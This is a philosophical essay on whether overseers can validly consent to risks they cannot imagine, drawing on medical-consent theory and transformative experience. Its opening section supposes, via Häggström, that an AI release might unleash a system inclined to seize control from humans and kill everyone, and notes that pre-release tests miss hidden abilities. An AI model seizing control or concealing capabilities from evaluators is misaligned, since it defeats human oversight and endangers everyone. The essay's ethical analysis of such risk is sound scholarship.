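# Can human overseers meaningfully consent to risks they cannot imagine?

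## What does it mean to consent to a risk nobody can imagine?

A person's valid consent makes it permissible to do something to them that would otherwise wrong them. Consent became central to medical ethics during the twentieth century, and from the 1980s some writers on engineering ethics wanted to use it to justify technological risks as well. The idea is hardest to apply to technologies that might cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Officials who approve such a technology, and the public that lives with the approval, accept the risk of an outcome that nobody has seen and perhaps nobody can picture. It is unclear whether this acceptance amounts to consent.

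*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) starts with a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether they should try to jump it. The passenger says no, because jumping would save only five minutes and carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Häggström thought the release might, at worst, unleash a system able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, possibly killing everyone. He notes three differences from the taxi. The passenger knows the probability of disaster, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are far larger, with eight billion lives at risk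 instead of four. And the driver asks, whereas Altman had asked hardly any of the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks all three call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. His argument about the stakes is slightly hasty, because the benefits are larger too. A product useful to many millions of people is worth much more than saving five minutes. His argument about asking is clearer, because the driver, though reckless, leaves the decision to the people whose lives he would be risking.

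The first nuclear test is an older case of risking everyone's lives without asking them. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project detonated the bomb in July 1945 anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but as Häggström says, the people in charge did not know that at the time.

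### What consent does

If the passengers had all agreed, the driver would still be foolish, but he would no longer wrong them by risking their lives. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) describes a perimeter of rights around each person's body, property and life. Consent removes that protection for one particular act and keeps it for everything else. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd called this "moral magic" because consent turns what would have been a kidnapping into a Sunday drive, or a trespass into a dinner party.

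According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an act only under a certain description of it. A passenger who agrees to "jump the bridge", thinking of it as a stunt, has not obviously agreed to a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing her family, even though the driver would do the same thing with the car under either description.

Writers on medical ethics usually list five components of informed consent:

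- **Competence:** the person is able to make this kind of decision.
- **Disclosure:** someone tells her the relevant facts.
- **Understanding:** she grasps them.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody forces or manipulates her into her answer.
- **Authorization:** she actually gives the permission. (Many lists just call this "consent".)

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept such a list as a catalogue but not as a definition. Disclosure, for example, is not always necessary. A physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows can give fully informed consent without being told anything. They say a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control.

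Authorizing something takes more than submitting to it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorized it, and many patients submit to doctors in much the same way. Doctors often miss the difference. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) reports a 1982 survey of American physicians in which only 26% connected the term "informed consent" with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining things to the patient.

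Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish autonomous authorization from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol agrees, after long thought and with full information, to give her injured twin a kidney, but her state doesn't let anyone under twenty-one legally consent to surgery. Carol has authorized the operation in the sense that matters morally, but the hospital still lacks legally effective consent. With unimaginable risks, the worry is the reverse case, in which a signature can satisfy every rule even though the person signing had little idea what she was permitting.

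### Consenting for oneself and approving for others

An overseer is a person or body with the authority to approve, halt or refuse an activity that puts others at risk. Examples include a drug regulator and a company board that decides whether to release a product. An overseer's approval rests on different rights from a patient's consent, so it is not the same act on a larger scale.

On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorizes an act uses her own right, power or control to give someone else the right to carry it out, and takes on some of the responsibility for it. A patient who agrees to surgery uses a right over her own body, but an overseer uses the powers of an office, and most of the lives at risk are other people's. The overseer's approval can therefore make the act rightful toward those people only if they, or some procedure that binds them, gave the overseer the authority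 to decide on their behalf.

The taxi passenger's answer could involve both acts. If she answers the driver before her relatives have spoken, her "yes" waives her own protection. Whether it also waives theirs depends on details the story omits, such as whether they are small children in her care or adults who can speak for themselves.

In established medical practice, when a patient cannot make a decision, a surrogate, usually a relative, makes it for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the patient's present wishes and values still count. The arrangement makes sense partly because the surrogate can grasp what the patient cannot. An overseer who approves an unprecedented risk may have more technical knowledge than the public, but she has not lived through the catastrophe either.

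Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, finds that in medicine the patient is treated as the sole authority on whether a risk to herself is worth taking. It is hard to give each person near a chemical plant or a phone mast that authority, because the same decision applies to all the neighbours. People also disagree more about what a technology is for than about what medicine is for, and estimates of a technology's risks depend more on the assumptions of whoever makes them. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure and should give each individual a less decisive say. Häggström doubts that the medical notion of consent suits whole societies at all, though he still wants democratic consent to advanced AI.

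People sometimes approve risks on others' behalf without claiming to have their consent. Governments, for example, change traffic rules in ways that affect how many people die on the roads, and few people think each driver must agree first.

### Three ways of failing to imagine

"Nobody can imagine it" may mean at least three things, and a person can suffer from one without the others.

The limit of experience is being unable to imagine in advance what living through an outcome would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul's example, which Jacobs retells, is an offer to become a vampire. However much the candidate reads about vampires, she cannot know from the inside what it is like to be one until she is one, and by then she may care about different things. (Paul's everyday case is having a first child.)

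The limit of feeling is being unable to respond emotionally to an outcome in proportion to its size. In Häggström's two cases, four people might die in the taxi and eight billion in the AI catastrophe, two billion times as many. The passenger can feel dread for the two relatives beside her. She may also know how many people the AI catastrophe could kill, but nobody can feel two billion times as much dread.

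A person reaches the limit of awareness when an outcome is not among the possibilities they consider. Häggström gives an example from the tests that AI companies run before releasing a model. No finite set of tests covers every situation the model will encounter, and since 2023 users have repeatedly found abilities that testers missed, many months after a model's release. "We do not know what we are missing," he writes. An overseer who relies on such tests has no mental picture of a missed ability and no numerical estimate of its risk.

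By comparison, the taxi passenger can imagine her risk fairly well. She has no experience of dying in a crash, which makes it somewhat harder, but few lives are at stake and the driver's question draws her attention to the danger.

### The main argument

Put together, these limits suggest that consent to such risks is impossible. The main argument runs as follows:

1. Imposing a grave risk on people is wrong unless they, or someone entitled to decide for them, validly consent.
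2. Consent is valid only if whoever gives it understands what is risked.
3. Understanding an outcome requires representing it adequately.
4. Nobody can adequately represent unprecedented catastrophes.
5. So nobody can validly consent to them.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If someone validly consents to the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, she understands what is risked (premise 2). If she understands it, she represents it adequately (premise 3). But she cannot represent it adequately (premise 4), so she does not validly consent.

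Premise 1, which that derivation does not use, adds the practical conclusion that if nobody can validly consent to such a risk, imposing it is wrong whenever it is grave. Appointing a better-informed overseer does not avoid this conclusion, because premise 4 applies to everyone. The argument does, however, apply differently to consent and refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient's refusal often stands even when she lacks the information needed to authorize treatment. People who cannot imagine a catastrophe might therefore be unable to permit it but still able to forbid it.

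Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and each has something behind it.

Premise 1 assumes that people have rights against danger as well as harm. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that nobody may put other people at risk of relevant harm without infringing a right of theirs, and that the people whose activities create the risks have rights too. The premise includes the word "grave" because virtually everything anyone does puts someone else at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid nearly all activity. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call this the problem of paralysis in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*. Häggström suspects that even crossing a street has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not object to a danger that small.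 But low probability alone does not make a risk slight. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average, though Häggström is wary of forbidding anything based on that calculation alone.

The second premise is the understanding requirement. Jacobs mentions a patient who badly wants children and accepts a treatment without knowing that it carries a high risk of sterility. She agreed to the treatment, but her consent is plainly flawed. How much a person must understand in order to consent is disputed, though no sensible view requires them to understand everything.

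The literature on who is fit to decide about their own treatment offers support for premise 3. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that a patient must appreciate what possible future states would "feel" like, not just know the facts about them. English judges have sometimes asked for the same. Black, Forsberg and Skelton (2023), in *Transformative Choice and Decision-Making Capacity*, discuss a boy under sixteen, a Jehovah's Witness, who refused a blood transfusion. The judge accepted that the boy knew he might die, but ruled that he could not make the decision because he did not grasp the pain, fear and distress that dying would involve. Neither the judge nor the doctor had told him how frightening the struggle for breath would be. With adults, the courts have rejected this requirement. When a woman known as Ms B wanted to come off a ventilator, one of her consultants argued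 that she could not give informed consent without first experiencing rehabilitation. The judge called that unrealistic, since people often have to make the gravest decisions without experience of the consequences.

Premise 4 draws support from evidence that people are bad at this kind of imagining even when the outcome is ordinary. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings "affective forecasting", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, numerous studies have found most people very poor at it. A patient facing an amputation can at least talk to someone who has had one, but nobody has lived through an unprecedented catastrophe, and a severe enough one would leave no survivors to describe it.

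The word "adequately" is a weak point in the argument because it appears in both premise 3 and premise 4 and must mean the same thing in each. If representing an outcome adequately means knowing what it would be like to live through, the limit of experience supports premise 4, but premise 3 then sets a demanding standard, which the court applied to the boy and refused to apply to Ms B. If it means feeling the outcome in proportion to its size, the limit of feeling supports premise 4, but premise 3 needs a reason why someone who knows the number of deaths but cannot feel it has failed to understand. If it means only having the outcome in mind and getting the main facts about it right, premise 3 is easy to accept, but premise 4 holds only for catastrophes that nobody has thought of or that everybody is badly mistaken about. The argument is invalid if it uses this easy reading for premise 3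 and a demanding one for premise 4.

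## How much must a person understand for consent to be valid?

According to premise 2 of the main argument, consent is valid only if the person giving it understands what is risked. Nearly everyone who writes about consent agrees that it requires some understanding, since a person with no idea what she is agreeing to has not agreed to it. Some philosophers think she must also understand the risks, while others think she can validly consent to something dangerous even if she badly misjudges the danger, provided nobody hid it from her.

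### The demanding view

Faden and Beauchamp hold the most influential version of the demanding view. They require consent to be an autonomous authorization, and a person is hardly governing her own life when she makes a decision without knowing what it may lead to. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) summarizes the position as requiring her to understand the nature and purpose of the action, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it.

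The demanding view requires less understanding than it may seem to. Bromwich and Rid's *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?* (2014) quotes Beauchamp as writing that "a grasp of the material facts is generally sufficient". Material facts are, roughly, those that the person consenting would count for or against going ahead. Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021) rejects the demanding view but offers a charitable reading of what it requires about risk, which is that the person should grasp roughly how likely and how bad the most common and the most serious harms are.

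Many participants in medical research do not meet even that standard. In a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, published by Joffe and colleagues in 2001, 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proven the trial treatment to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Sixty-four percent did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. In a literature review that Bromwich and Rid cite, 14 of 23 studies found that at most half of participants could name or recognise risks and side effects.

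People understand simpler matters better. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies and found that about three quarters of participants knew they could withdraw at any time. Some recent results are better overall. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* reports a randomized trial in which 86.4% of 884 people scored at least five out of seven on a comprehension test, and adding a video made no difference.

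If the demanding view is right, many research participants did not validly consent, and researchers have been doing things to their bodies without permission. Few people react as though that were true. Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which a panel of experts agreed on the facts a person must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for research. About a third of potential participants still missed at least one of these facts after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel then declined to exclude the people who had missed them. Millum and Bromwich think this relaxed attitude may be justified. The attitude alone is weak evidence against the demanding view, because people also tolerate wrongs when stopping them would mean giving up a lot.

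### The thin view

Millum and Bromwich's better argument in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) starts from the idea that consent waives a right against one particular act. They think such a waiver can fail in two ways that involve information. Someone else may have controlled the person's decision by controlling what the person knew, or the person may never have agreed to this particular act.

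Millum and Bromwich argue that disclosure exists to prevent researchers from controlling a participant's decision. They compare two researchers testing a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. The first knows only about A and B. She tells her participant about both and adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees to take the drug. The second also knows about C but hides it, and otherwise tells her participant the same things. Both participants understand the same things, yet the consent seems valid when the researcher didn't know about C and invalid when she hid it, so the participants' understanding cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich argue that a researcher who hides C chooses what the participant gets to consider, and so takes over part of his decision.

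A researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it bears on the decision, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also explain it in words he can follow, and good intentions do not excuse her from either duty. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) describes a 1963 case in which researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The physician who sought consent from most of them described the injection as a skin test for immunity. Nobody mentioned cancer, partly because the researchers did not want to frighten people who were already weak.

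In the comparison between the two researchers, both participants know that the drug may have unknown risks, so each has knowingly agreed to run some risk he cannot name. The comparison therefore does not show whether consent is valid when someone is told that a drug may kill him but does not understand the warning.

For that, Millum and Bromwich need their account of understanding. A doctor asks whether she may draw a patient's blood. He mishears, thinks she is asking about the traffic, and says yes. He has plainly not consented to the needle. From cases like this they derive three things that a person must understand:

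- that she is giving consent;
- how to give or refuse it;
- what she is consenting to.

The risks are missing from the list on purpose, because a person who knows what an injection is can agree to have one and still sensibly ask what the risks are. She cannot agree to it if she still needs to ask what the doctor is proposing to do. Similarly, a person can lend her car without knowing why the borrower wants it.

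The phrase "what she is consenting to" needs a careful definition because every act fits many descriptions. The hardest case in the 2018 paper concerns Vincent, who is squeamish about needles. His doctor wants a muscle sample from his arm and asks if she may insert a needle. He pictures the thin kind used for taking blood, but she means a much wider one, which he would have refused if he had looked at it.

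Millum and Bromwich do not think Vincent's wrong picture of the needle settles whether he consented. If Freya texts Massimo that she is waiting outside in her car, he may imagine a red Corvette and find a white Mini, but she has still communicated with him. In their view, Vincent's consent depends on the overlap between what the doctor meant and what he took her to mean. He has consented to the wide needle if he took her to mean a medical needle of any kind, but not if he took her to mean the thin kind specifically. This part of the thin view bears most directly on unimaginable risks, because it allows a person to understand a proposal while picturing it wrongly.

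Even on the thin view, it can be wrong to enrol someone who has given valid consent. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who has epilepsy and agrees to join an early trial of a device that surgeons will implant in his brain. He stares out of the window during the explanation, barely skims the form and asks no questions. He does know that the surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may well be valid. Millum and Bromwich still think it would be wrong to enrol him, because researchers have a separate duty to help people decide well, and this duty becomes more stringent as the stakes rise. A researcher who enrolled Billy would fail to take care of him but would not violate his rights.

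There is also some reason to doubt that the thin view defeats premise 2. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a patient has to understand the aspects of an act that would violate his rights if the doctor went ahead without permission. With a blood draw, these are the needle and the removal of blood. But premise 1 of the main argument is that people have a right not to have others expose them to grave risks. If they do, the exposure itself needs permission, and a person who doesn't know about it doesn't know what she is permitting. Someone who accepts premise 1 therefore cannot treat the risk as a side fact about the act. The problem is easy to overlook in medicine, where the act that needs permission is usually touching or cutting.

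### Knowing how large a risk is

Dougherty agrees that disclosure and understanding serve separate purposes, but thinks both matter more than Millum and Bromwich allow. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them isn't controlling anyone, but she has still let her participants down. On Dougherty's account, whoever asks for consent has a duty to help the other person decide, and cannot rely on a "yes" that results from failing to do so. This duty covers only what the person asking could reasonably know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to disclose undiscovered dangers, but one who did so in 2000 without mentioning the radiation would not have valid consent.

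Dougherty's main case against the thin view, which involves no failure of disclosure, concerns a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic could pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers on their way could do it safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. The medic and the refugee share no language. The medic mimes moving the refugee, who answers with a thumbs-up.

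The refugee seems to know that this is consent, how to give it, and what the medic is about to do. Dougherty still denies that the thumbs-up authorizes the move, because the refugee has no idea of the risk or the other options. The medic must do whatever is best for the refugee, as with someone unconscious. This sounds right, but Millum and Bromwich could say of the refugee, as they do of Billy, that the consent is valid but the medic owes something more. The medic would probably do the same thing on either account, so it is hard to use the case to choose between them.

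Dougherty's requirement is still fairly modest. A patient who tries and fails to follow an explanation of an operation's side effects may still know that they are likely and minor. She can then take responsibility for not knowing exactly what they are, but not for being unaware that a major risk exists or roughly how large it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions related proposals on which consent can remain valid if a patient knows that she understands poorly and either withholds judgment or wants to go ahead anyway.

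In *When Understanding Fails*, Pinto (2024) thinks recent accounts of consent are wrong about the COVID-19 vaccine trials. Pinto describes a dose-escalation trial whose purpose was to keep raising the dose until participants became ill. In placebo trials, people who received the placebo could not take a real vaccine because that would have compromised the results. Pinto argues that participants who missed these facts did not legitimately consent, even if they had a good opportunity to learn them. Pinto proposes that, to consent, a person must understand when what she is agreeing to departs from the norms of the medicine she knows.

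Pinto's rule is plausible because people fill the gaps in an explanation with what they expect from a doctor, and doctors do not normally raise a dose until the patient gets sick. Millum and Bromwich can accommodate some of this, since they say that a nurse who asks to "draw blood" and then takes two pints has gone beyond what the patient agreed to. For an overseer, the rule would matter most when an approval looks routine. An official who has approved hundreds of products, none of which could harm more than a few thousand people, would have to notice that the next one could harm everybody. The rule is less useful when an activity is so new that it has no familiar norms to depart from.

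### Consent under one description

The taxi passenger who agrees only to "jump the bridge" illustrates a general problem. O'Neill (2001) points out in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent, like belief or hope, is a propositional attitude, so it is always directed at a particular description. Such attitudes are "referentially opaque", meaning they need not carry over from one true description of a thing to another. For example, Oedipus agreed to marry the queen of Thebes without agreeing to marry his mother, though they were the same woman.

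O'Neill adds that consent to an act does not automatically extend to what the act logically implies or causes. For example, someone who consents to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news.

A company board that approves "the release of the new model" has therefore not obviously approved a chance of catastrophe, even if the release can't happen without that chance. An official who reads the words "a 1% chance of human extinction" may also not have considered what they imply. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to an average of 80 million deaths. If extinction happened, her own children would die and nobody would be born afterwards. O'Neill concludes that people fully consent to rather little, so an appeal to consent can justify rather little.

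Applied strictly, this would rule out almost all consent. A patient who agrees to surgery has surely agreed to a scar, whether or not it crossed her mind. Millum and Bromwich can explain this because they hold that people can infer from the context of a request much of what its words leave out. Their explanation works for scars because everybody knows that surgery leaves them, but it works much less well for an unprecedented technology, where the developer and the overseer may have very different ideas of what "release" involves.

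### Showing that one has understood

Asking an official whether she has understood will not reveal whether she has thought through such implications. Bair (2026), in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, argues that medicine relies far too much on such questions. Hospitals treat understanding as a private mental state produced by information, and then ask patients whether they have reached it. Bair follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom understanding is a capacity that people demonstrate in use. On this view, it is better to have patients show their understanding, as in the "teach-back" method, where they explain the procedure in their own words. Bair says that such methods improve comprehension more consistently than making consent forms easier to read.

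It matters what a person must do to show understanding, because recalling a fact is much easier than using it. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* reports that participants answered about 90% of the factual questions about a study correctly, but only about 35% of them correctly answered the one question that required an inference. A single question is limited evidence, but the gap is very large.

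Bair's argument is a reason not to treat a missing feeling or mental picture as proof that a person has failed to understand, since she may be able to explain and use a fact without either. It leaves open how much she must understand. It also conflicts with the thin view in practice, because Bair would judge a consent process by what people can show they have understood, whereas Millum and Bromwich often regard proper disclosure as enough once the person knows what she is permitting.

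### Whether the standard should rise with the risk

It seems natural to require more for consent to brain surgery than for consent to giving blood. Bromwich and Rid agree, but they think the conditions for valid consent are the same at every level of risk, and that the researcher must do more to check that they are met when the risk is higher. For a study involving three blood draws, she can explain the facts plainly and accept a yes. For a study with moderate risks, she should ask some informal questions, and for a dangerous one she will probably need a formal quiz, perhaps given by an independent colleague.

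As an activity becomes more dangerous, fewer people who understand the danger will agree to it, especially if it does them no good, but the danger does not deter people who have not noticed it. Because of this selection effect, misunderstandings become more common among those who consent, so a person's agreement to something very dangerous is some reason to suspect that they have misunderstood it.

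This reasoning carries over to overseers reasonably well. If most people who grasped a 1% chance of extinction would refuse to approve it, an official's willingness to sign is a reason to test her understanding. The developer who wants her signature should not set the test. The inference is weaker when she expects the technology to bring enormous benefits, because she might then sign even if she understood the risk perfectly. More testing can only show whether she knows what she is approving, not lower the risk.

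### An overseer signs

Suppose an overseer signs an approval that states "a 1% chance of human extinction". She explains that extinction means everyone dies and leaves no descendants, and that 1% is the chance of drawing the one black ball from a bag of a hundred, but she feels nothing as she says this.

On the demanding view, she understands the risk fairly well. She knows how likely the outcome is and how many people it would kill, and the passages from Beauchamp require her to have relevant beliefs about consequences, but not to feel dread. But the sentence does not mention benefits or alternatives. Unless she knows about those from elsewhere, she has not given an informed authorization. It is also unclear how much she must know about the extinction itself, such as how quickly people would die and how much they would suffer.

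Her lack of feeling creates an odder problem for the demanding view. On Faden and Beauchamp's version, a fact is material if it would incline her for or against consenting. If she is so unmoved that the 1% would not affect her decision, then it is not material to her, and it seems she need not understand it. Defenders could avoid this by asking what would matter to a reasonable person, but then they are no longer relying on what matters to the person consenting.

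On the thin view, she meets the standard for understanding more easily. She knows that she is giving permission, that she gives it by signing, and what it permits. Her inability to imagine the risk matters no more than Massimo's red Corvette. But if the developer privately puts the chance at 5%, her consent is invalid however well she understood the sentence, because the developer has controlled her decision. The thin view also leaves the duty of care unsettled. Millum and Bromwich say that this duty grows with the stakes, but they have individual patients in mind and do not say how demanding it becomes when everyone's life is at stake.

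Dougherty's standard gives a similar result if the overseer knows the alternatives, since she knows that the risk exists and roughly how large it is. It remains unclear whether she can take responsibility for what she does not understand. A patient who does so bears the consequences herself, but the consequences of the overseer's choice would fall mostly on other people, and her willingness does not give her the right to make that choice.

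Bair's account suggests testing whether the signer can reason about a 1% chance of extinction as well as explain what the phrase means. An examiner could ask whether she would still sign if the chance were 10%, or how large a benefit would justify the 1% risk. The examiner could also ask her to choose between a 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that half of humanity dies. Expected deaths are five times higher in the second case, 400 million against 80 million, but there would be survivors who could rebuild. If her answers change with the facts and she can defend them, there is good reason to think she understands what she signed. If she would sign at any figure and cannot say why, she probably does not understand it, even if she explained the words well.

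The hardest case is an overseer who passes every such test and still feels nothing. Buchanan and Brock want a patient to appreciate what an outcome would "feel" like, so they might say that the overseer has not fully understood. Neither the thin view nor Bair's account gives a reason to agree.

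## Must you be able to imagine an outcome in order to understand it?

Premise 3 of the main argument is that a person understands an outcome only if she can represent it adequately. On one reading, this means she must know what living through it would be like. The best support for that reading comes from L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. Paul writes about rational choice, but others have applied her argument to consent.

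### Vampires and first children

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts with how couples are supposed to decide whether to have a baby. They imagine life with and without a child and pick whichever seems better. In decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, this means estimating how good each outcome would be, weighting it by its probability, and choosing the act with the highest expected value. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child cannot make even a rough estimate, because the value she needs is the value of what having a child will be like for her.

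To explain why, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red for the first time, she learns what seeing red is like. Before then, nothing in her past lets her predict whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Even if someone told her she would feel joy, she wouldn't know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, and thinks a person who has not yet seen and touched her own newborn is in the same position as Mary before she leaves the room.

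Epistemic transformation is often harmless. As Jacobs notes in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, trying a new fruit is enough. But having a first child also tends to change what the parent cares about, which Paul calls personal transformation. Her vampire case shows why this makes the choice harder. Suppose the candidate is a committed vegan who loves sunbathing. As a vampire, she would find both veganism and sunbathing repugnant. Vampire life looks dreadful by her current values but may look splendid by the values she would have afterwards, and it isn't obvious which she should use.

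Someone deciding whether to become a vampire could ask the vampires. Paul rejects this approach and, according to Jacobs, even calls it "disastrous". If a woman who doesn't want children has a child because a survey shows that parents are more satisfied with their lives, Paul thinks she has handed her decision to the experts and given up her autonomy. Jacobs largely agrees. A 0% regret rate among vampires is less reassuring than it sounds, because the candidate is partly deciding who to become.

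Paul can accept that the survey is accurate and the vampires are telling the truth, but she objects to letting such reports settle a choice that people should make for themselves.

### Replies to Paul

Several critics think Paul exaggerates how little a would-be parent knows. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) that many people have helped bring up a younger sibling, a niece or a nephew. He adds that anyone deciding on a second or third child has direct experience to go on. Paul's claim is only about the first child, so the point about later children doesn't count against it. She answers the point about nieces and nephews by observing that parents often say no amount of babysitting prepared them.

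Kind's *What Imagination Teaches* (2018) offers a more general reply. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out what a new trail to an oasis would be like by adding, removing and adjusting pieces of what she already knows. Kind calls this imaginative scaffolding. She thinks people can imagine parental love this way too, starting from their love for their parents, friends or dog. Most people who say they couldn't imagine parental love in advance probably tried for a few minutes at most, and imagining is a skill that takes practice. Kind's son tried a trick ping-pong serve hundreds or perhaps thousands of times before he could land it about once in three attempts.

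Kind's evidence that anyone has succeeded is thin. A few people in her audiences told her that they had seriously tried to imagine parental love beforehand and had got it about right. But they said so after becoming parents, when it is hard to remember accurately what they had imagined. Kind also concedes that Mary may be an exception, because seeing red does not seem to be made up of parts Mary already knows. Kind's reply is still useful for thinking about catastrophes, because it gives us a reason to ask whether an outcome is made up of things people have already experienced.

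Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that a person can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience before having it. This is plausible for many bad experiences. Someone who has never broken a leg doesn't know exactly what it is like, but she knows she would give up a lot to avoid it.

### Consent to psychedelic therapy

In psychedelic therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin or LSD with a therapist's support. Jacobs thinks the treatment can be transformative in both of Paul's senses. The experience can be unlike anything the patient has known, and it may change her priorities. In a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18% of participants reported welcome changes in their values and 5% reported changes for the worse. In another trial, long-term smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day took psilocybin to quit. Those who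 succeeded often said that quitting was one of the least important effects.

Jacobs separates two functions of informed consent, authorizing a treatment and helping patients choose by their own values. He thinks patients can authorize a treatment even if they can't imagine its effects. A gambler can pay $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, for an unknown "surprise" if it lands on 1. This may be foolish, but the choice is still his. Medicine requires more understanding than gambling does, and Jacobs thinks patients can usually meet that standard if someone warns them about the strange effects and introduces them to former patients. But they can't weigh the treatment by their own values and have to make a leap of faith, because they don't know what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards.

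Jacobs reserves the term "informed consent" for consent that serves both functions, so he concludes that informed consent to this therapy is impossible, but not that the therapy is wrong. In *Excusing Psychedelics and Accommodating Psychedelics*, Jacobs (2025) points out that medicine already has other tools for people who cannot give informed consent, such as proxy consent for a three-year-old and implied consent for an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death.

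Jacobs's conclusion is much weaker than that of the main argument, which is about valid consent, because he thinks patients can still give valid consent. Even if he is right about everything, people who cannot choose a transformative risk by their own values might still be able to permit it.

Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, think Jacobs concedes too much to Paul. They set out the "transformation argument": psychedelic experiences are often transformative, so nobody can understand them without having had them, and since consent requires understanding, nobody can consent to them beforehand. This closely resembles the main argument. They accept that the transformation argument is valid but think its premises are weak.

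One of their complaints is that nobody had measured whether psychedelic experiences are transformative in Paul's sense. Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues, including McGuire, provide some evidence from interviews with 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. Twenty reported insights that seemed out of reach without the drugs, and 25 reported changes in their identity, values, desires or behaviour. These numbers can't show how common such changes are among patients, and the insights that seemed out of reach without the drugs may not have been.

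Kious and colleagues also argue that transformation is a matter of degree. Nobody knows exactly what appendicitis is like without having had it, and a conversation with a stranger can change a person's values. This is true, but it does little to support their case, because an experience can be slightly new without being as new as losing one's sense of self on LSD.

Kious and colleagues' better objection is that the transformation argument would also invalidate consent that hardly anyone questions. A patient who agrees to a life-saving amputation, or to a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, can't fully appreciate what life will be like afterwards. They conclude that consent requires adequate understanding, not complete understanding, and that testimony and statistics can supply much of it. A patient with no decisive reason either way can still choose autonomously, and they call such a choice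 arational rather than irrational.

They also doubt that a transformative choice cuts a patient off from her own values. She can use her present values to judge a range of futures, including ones in which her values are different, as an addict does when entering treatment to stop wanting a drug. One of the three authors has no interest in ever taking psychedelics, largely because they like the values they have. That author seems to be choosing by their own values, even without knowing what a trip is like.

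Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, gives more weight to the differences between experiences. A relationship changes people gradually, so they can reconsider along the way, and someone who dislikes a new city can move back, but a single psychedelic session can change a person irreversibly. Villiger still thinks patients can often give informed consent, because they know that they want to leave a bad situation and that the therapy is an effective way out.

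A catastrophe could also be sudden and irreversible, but Villiger's solution works less well for that case because most people who face the risk are not trying to escape their present lives. They know that a catastrophe would leave them much worse off, which is enough for an informed refusal. To accept the risk for good reasons, they would need to know what they might gain from the technology and how that compares with what they might lose.

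### Whether imagining gives knowledge

If an overseer can't imagine a catastrophe, how much she has lost depends partly on whether imagining it would have taught her anything. Philosophers have mostly thought it wouldn't. Jean-Paul Sartre held that an image contains only what its maker already knew, and Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that imaginings can't inform us about the world because we control them. But opinion has shifted over the past decade or so, according to Myers's survey *Imagination as a Source of Empirical Justification*.

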